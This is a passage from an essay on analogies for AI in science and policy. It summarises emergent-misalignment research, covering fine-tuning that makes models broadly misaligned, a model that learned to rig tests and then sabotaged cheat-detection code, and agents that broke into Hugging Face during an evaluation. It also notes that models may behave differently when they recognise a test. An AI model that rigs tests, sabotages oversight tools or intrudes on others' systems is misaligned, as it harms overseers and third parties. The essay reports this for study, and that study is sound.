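In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) obtained the effect with different training data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

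One explanation is that a language model learns from its text to imitate many kinds of character, and that the new training makes a malicious one more likely. In a simplified version, each example changes the odds that the assistant is malicious by the factor

Pr(hidden flaw | malicious assistant) / Pr(hidden flaw | helpful assistant).

If a malicious assistant would hide a flaw half the time and a helpful one would leave a flaw by mistake one time in 20, each flawed example multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 10. Three such examples would turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into even odds. When a teacher asks for flawed code, both assistants would supply it, so flawed code hardly changes the odds. Gradient descent does not literally do this calculation, but the account fits the control experiments.

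*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides more direct support. Researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find a feature in the misaligned models that was associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour.

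In the earlier experiments, the researchers wrote the bad examples themselves, but in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. They gave it information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where it could succeed by cheating, for example by making a test program report success without solving the problem. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

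Evidence about motives also comes from outside planned experiments. The research organisation METR (August 2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### Which comparisons predicted these results

Turner and colleagues mention that experts surveyed before Betley's results came out found them highly unexpected. Any comparisons those experts had in mind had not led them to expect that training a model on flawed code would produce praise for enslaving humans. In hindsight, some comparisons fit the result much better than others.

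| Comparison | What it suggests about training on flawed code | How well this fits |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The model acquires a drive linked to the reward, such as an urge to insert flaws | Poorly, because the change spread to unrelated conversations |
| Breeding | Traits that nobody selected may change too | Partly, but it doesn't say which traits |
| Chimpanzee | Danger comes from the animal's nature, despite its upbringing | Poorly, because the new training caused the change |
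| Golden retriever | A friendly dog that learns one bad habit stays friendly | Poorly |
| Child | A child taught to deceive may become dishonest in general, but not if the deception is part of a game | Well, including the classroom control |

The comparison with a child fits the result best, but it would also have fitted the opposite result, since many children learn to cheat at one thing and stay honest elsewhere. It would count as a prediction only if someone had said in advance which kind of child the model would resemble.

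The evolution argument fits flattery and METR's finding better. It implies that systems might pursue things connected with their reward instead of what their developers wanted, and an interest in the scorer is an example. But we could expect the same simply because training rewards scores, so these cases don't show that the comparison with evolution added anything. METR's finding also concerns the agents' apparent motives in one incident, which may differ from any lasting goal.

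A comparison that fits only in hindsight can still suggest an experiment. People who bluff in a card game don't usually conclude that they are dishonest, because the game allows bluffing. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried something similar by telling the model during training that cheating on the tasks was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour didn't appear.

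## What comparisons with hazardous technologies support in policy

People who argue for AI laws often compare AI to a dangerous technology that governments already control, such as nuclear weapons, germs or airliners. Each of these has a set of rules that has been in use for decades. Before applying any one of those rules to AI, we need to know what makes it work in the original case and whether AI shares that feature.

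### Nuclear weapons

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with this wording in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The statement compares how bad the outcomes could be, so someone can accept it and still think that nuclear controls are a poor model for controlling AI.

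Those controls depend on a fact about materials. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. If the waste from enrichment still contains 0.3 per cent, each kilogram of weapons material requires

(0.90 − 0.003) / (0.0071 − 0.003) ≈ 219 kilograms of natural uranium.

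Enough for one bomb takes about six tonnes, plus a large plant to enrich it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can then check a plant's books:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

If a thief takes five kilograms, the closing stock is five kilograms short.

Advanced AI chips are similar in some ways. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, in buildings that are hard to hide. Training Llama 3.1, for instance, would take 16,000 processors about 80 days.

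The comparison between AI chips and uranium is weaker in two respects. First, ordinary reactor fuel is too dilute for a bomb, but the chips that train a weather model can also train a dangerous model. Second, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb barely changes from year to year, while the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a job that takes 16,000 chips today will take about 600 in three years. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a precedent in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above fixed thresholds, which didn't account for how quickly the technology was changing.

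Trained weights are not like uranium at all. A thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so the stock-taking equation shows nothing missing. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying Llama 3.1's 810 gigabytes takes

810 × 8 / 10 = 648 seconds, or about 11 minutes.

The nuclear comparison supports a rule requiring chip makers and data centres to report large concentrations of chips, as long as someone keeps revising the reporting threshold. It doesn't support any rule that relies on counting copies of a model or getting them back after a theft or a public release.

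### Pathogens

In *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* (2024), David Manheim objected to the popular comparison between AI and biological risks. He pointed out that pathogens attack human bodies, which change little and which doctors have studied intensively. AI could do harm through computers, power grids, financial markets, courts or elections, few of which were built to withstand attack. He added that public health had established treaties, funding and safety standards, while AI had almost none.

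The first objection is stronger than the others because it is about the hazard itself. A vaccine works because a virus has to enter the body and infect cells in a particular way, but AI misuse has no single route to block. The other objections are about institutions, which people can change. In 2024 Manheim wrote that nobody knew what AI incidents to report or to whom. Since then, the European Union has begun to require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and California has passed a law with a similar requirement. The lack of such rules was not a reason against borrowing them from biology. Manheim says that the differences are a reason for caution, but don't by themselves rule out similar approaches.

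Self-spread matters more to the comparison. If each infected person infects two others, the twentieth round of infection alone brings

2²⁰ ≈ 1 million new cases.

One escaped organism can start an epidemic, which is why laboratories spend so much on airlocks and filters. Model files don't spread like this, because somebody has to copy them. An AI agent that could break into computers might copy itself, but it would need powerful servers wherever it went. Developers should test for this ability rather than assume it from the comparison with germs.

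Laboratory containment remains a useful precedent because microbiologists can harm outsiders while they are still studying a pathogen, and AI developers can do the same with a model, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. This supports requiring developers to contain models during training and testing, with stricter precautions for more capable models. Anthropic adopted a version of this in 2023, with AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels.

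Such a rule would probably need more outside inspection than its biological counterpart. Manheim notes that researchers generally accept precautions with pathogens because their own safety depends on them. But when an AI developer's agent attacks another company's computers, that company is harmed before the developer is.

Biologists also know much more than AI researchers about what they are containing. They can identify a virus from its genome and look up how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. The United States can therefore keep a list of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, and require laboratories to register before working with them. A similar list of dangerous AI models would be much less useful. Researchers can't read a model's abilities from its weights, and a little further training can change its behaviour, as Betley's experiment with flawed code showed, so a harmless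 model could become dangerous without the list reflecting it.

### Aircraft certification

Aviation regulators require that any failure likely to destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which they usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could show this by test flights. If an aircraft flies n hours without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably consistent with this (at the 95 per cent level) satisfies

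(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

To get p down to one in a billion, a single aircraft would have to fly for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Engineers calculate the risk from the parts instead. Suppose each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both systems, the chance of losing both is about 10⁻⁶, which is 10,000 times higher than if the failures were independent. Engineers therefore try to keep the causes separate, but in 1989 one exploding engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10.

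A developer can accumulate three billion test hours in about four months by running a million copies of an AI model at once. But the tests provide little evidence about situations they leave out, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A second copy is also a poor backup, because it has the same flaws as the first.

| What certification relies on | In aviation | In AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
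| A physical model | Engineers calculate the load on a wing, then bend a real one to 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service | Developers can forecast average loss fairly well, but not which abilities and faults a new model will have |
| Known failure modes | Metal fatigue, icing, stalls and engine failure, each with its own tests | A growing list that includes sycophancy and cheating on tasks, with no reason to think it complete |
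| An accident record | Decades of public investigations | A few years of incidents, many known only because the companies disclosed them |

AI thus lacks the first of these, has part of the second and has only begun on the third. AI developers also can't borrow aviation's approach to software. Regulators ask developers of flight software to trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test it, rather than to give the probability that it will fail. Nobody can trace and test learned weights in this way.

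Certification sometimes fails in aviation too. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX, although a faulty reading from one sensor could make its software push the nose down repeatedly. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet, investigators published the causes, and Boeing had to change the design.

Aviation's response to accidents is the best thing for AI policy to borrow. It depends on aircraft of the same design sharing faults and on investigators being able to reconstruct what happened. Both conditions hold for AI, in some ways better than for aircraft, because copies of a model are identical and an investigator with complete logs can often run the model again on the same input. The comparison therefore supports independent investigation of serious incidents, with published findings and the power to suspend a model, although nobody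 can suspend copies that people have already downloaded. It does not support certifying a general-purpose model as safe for every use.

### How comparisons enter policy

Maas's review groups 55 comparisons by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, a stochastic parrot), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what it is for (a weapon, an adviser) or what it does to society (a pollutant, a revolution).

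Maas also distinguishes five stages at which a comparison can affect policy.

1. Invention: in the early 2000s, the phrase "computer on wheels" arguably helped to keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled one.
2. Research: comparing computer code to legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does to society.
3. The agenda: campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and landmines with vivid accounts of the injuries, but the same approach has done less for the campaign against "killer robots".
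4. Policymaking: if officials treat AI as a product, they turn to product safety law, which may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a model.
5. Legislation and the courts: in copyright cases, artists have called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders compare them to an art inspector who measures pictures without keeping them.

Most of these are case histories, in which a comparison and a policy appeared together. The American military called the internet "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea, and later set up a Cyber Command. It might have set up the command whatever it called the internet, because other countries were attacking its computers.

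*Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, found no academic analysis of the everyday terms "guardrails" or "alignment" as metaphors. It quotes Jack Stilgoe's response to a warning that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path: "Shouldn't we move to a different path?"

### What the public compares AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest collection of comparisons made by the public. The researchers asked about 1,000 Americans a month, for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". The samples matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and education. About 11,800 answers remained after the researchers removed those that seemed chatbot-written. A program grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 themes. The most common were a tool and a brain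 (10 per cent each), a search engine (9 per cent), and an assistant and a robot (8 per cent each), while only 57 people called AI a thief.

To measure how human each comparison made AI sound, they replaced AI with a pronoun and had a language model estimate which pronoun was likelier:

score = log [Pr("he" or "she") / Pr("it")].

The comparison "AI is a teacher" has a positive score because "he is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". The share of comparisons with positive scores rose by 34 per cent over the period. Warmth, measured from the words people used, rose by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent.

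People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 themes raised this to 15 per cent, and adding warmth, competence and human-likeness raised it to 21 per cent. But as Cheng and colleagues stress, the survey can't show whether calling AI a friend, for example, makes people trust it or whether they call it a friend because they already do.

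### Do comparisons change people's minds?

The best-known experiments on this question concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky first asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus or a real wild beast in a city. People suggested finding the source of the virus and preventing its spread, or catching the beast and then caging or killing it. Other participants then read a report that called crime in an invented city either a virus or a beast. Most people in both groups favoured tougher enforcement, but the majority was larger in the group that read about a beast.

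Later results are mixed. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* describes four follow-up experiments that added a version of the report with neither metaphor. Two of them also asked for people's views before they read anything. Reading any version of the report made people more supportive of enforcement, and the metaphor made no detectable difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then repeated their own studies and reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that they still found the effect. If one word does affect people's views on crime, the effect is probably small and depends on the details of the experiment.

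*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on AI. Participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version described the systems in human terms, using phrases such as "how they think", and the other gave the same facts without such language. Another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After people who failed a reading test were excluded, 815 participants remained.

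The study compared the human and neutral wording on 13 measures, including whether AI will replace doctors and whether people will lose control of it. When results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The articles about catastrophe had a much larger effect. Readers came to view AI's effect on society less favourably, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also became less confident in safety testing, although the questions on that topic differed before and after reading, which may explain part of the shift.

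A text's claims about AI therefore mattered more than whether it used human terms, at least right after one reading. Hou and colleagues allow that years of exposure could have a larger effect. One of the articles about catastrophe compared AI to nuclear weapons, but the experiment didn't test that comparison separately from the rest of the text, so we can't tell whether it changed anyone's mind.

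### Why lawyers keep using analogies

Comparisons with AI often fail, but Maas thinks it may be impossible to write laws without them. Even a plain definition favours some comparisons over others. Researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance, which may direct their attention to future threats.

Courts also have a good reason to use analogies, because they are supposed to treat like cases alike and can't postpone a lawsuit until scientists understand neural networks. Legislators and diplomats often extend an existing rule because a new one would reopen old disputes, especially when dozens of countries would have to agree to a new treaty. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports that Maas thinks regulators and courts probably have no alternative to analogies.

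In law, whether a comparison holds usually depends on the reason for the rule. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects companies that run websites from liability for other people's words, such as users' posts. If a chatbot is like a search engine, the same protection might cover the company that runs it. The comparison seems sound when the chatbot links to somebody else's page, but weak when it invents an accusation against a real person, because the chatbot composed those words itself. A court can work this out without knowing how the model produces its sentences.

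The need to decide quickly justifies using an imperfect comparison, but it doesn't make the comparison more accurate. Lawmakers who rely on one can require a review after a year or two, when there will be more evidence about AI itself.

### Using several comparisons together

Maas recommends asking which features of AI a comparison emphasises, which it hides, what other comparisons were available, and what each would imply for the law, rather than looking for one correct metaphor. Leong suggests pairing each comparison with a rival, and Maas goes further by also asking what follows for policy. Maas says the method needs much more work, and he doesn't test whether officials who use it make better decisions.

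Deciding whether to let a company publish a model's weights is one example of how comparisons with hazardous technologies could inform policy. Maas discusses the first two comparisons in the table, and the third applies the nuclear case.

| Weights are like | What this suggests | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific finding | Publish, so that others can check and build on the work | A paper describes a method, but a model can carry out much of the work for someone who doesn't understand it |
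| A flaw in software | Disclose, so that defenders can repair it | Engineers can often patch a program quickly, but nobody can quickly patch people's readiness to believe a convincing fraud |
| Bomb material | Never release | Weapons-grade uranium has few peaceful uses, and a model has many |

The most useful question in the table, in the middle row, is how quickly defenders could repair whatever the model helps people to attack. A company can investigate this before it publishes anything, for example by giving the model to banks and hospitals first and recording how long they take to fix the weaknesses it finds. The comparison with software flaws is a fair guide for that kind of attack if repairs take days, but not if they take years, in which case early publication would mostly help attackers.

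Counting how many comparisons favour each side would be a mistake. Several comparisons can share one error. For example, the comparisons with a scientific finding and a software flaw may both wrongly assume that defenders gain more from openness than attackers do. Someone who wanted a particular answer could also keep adding comparisons until most supported it.
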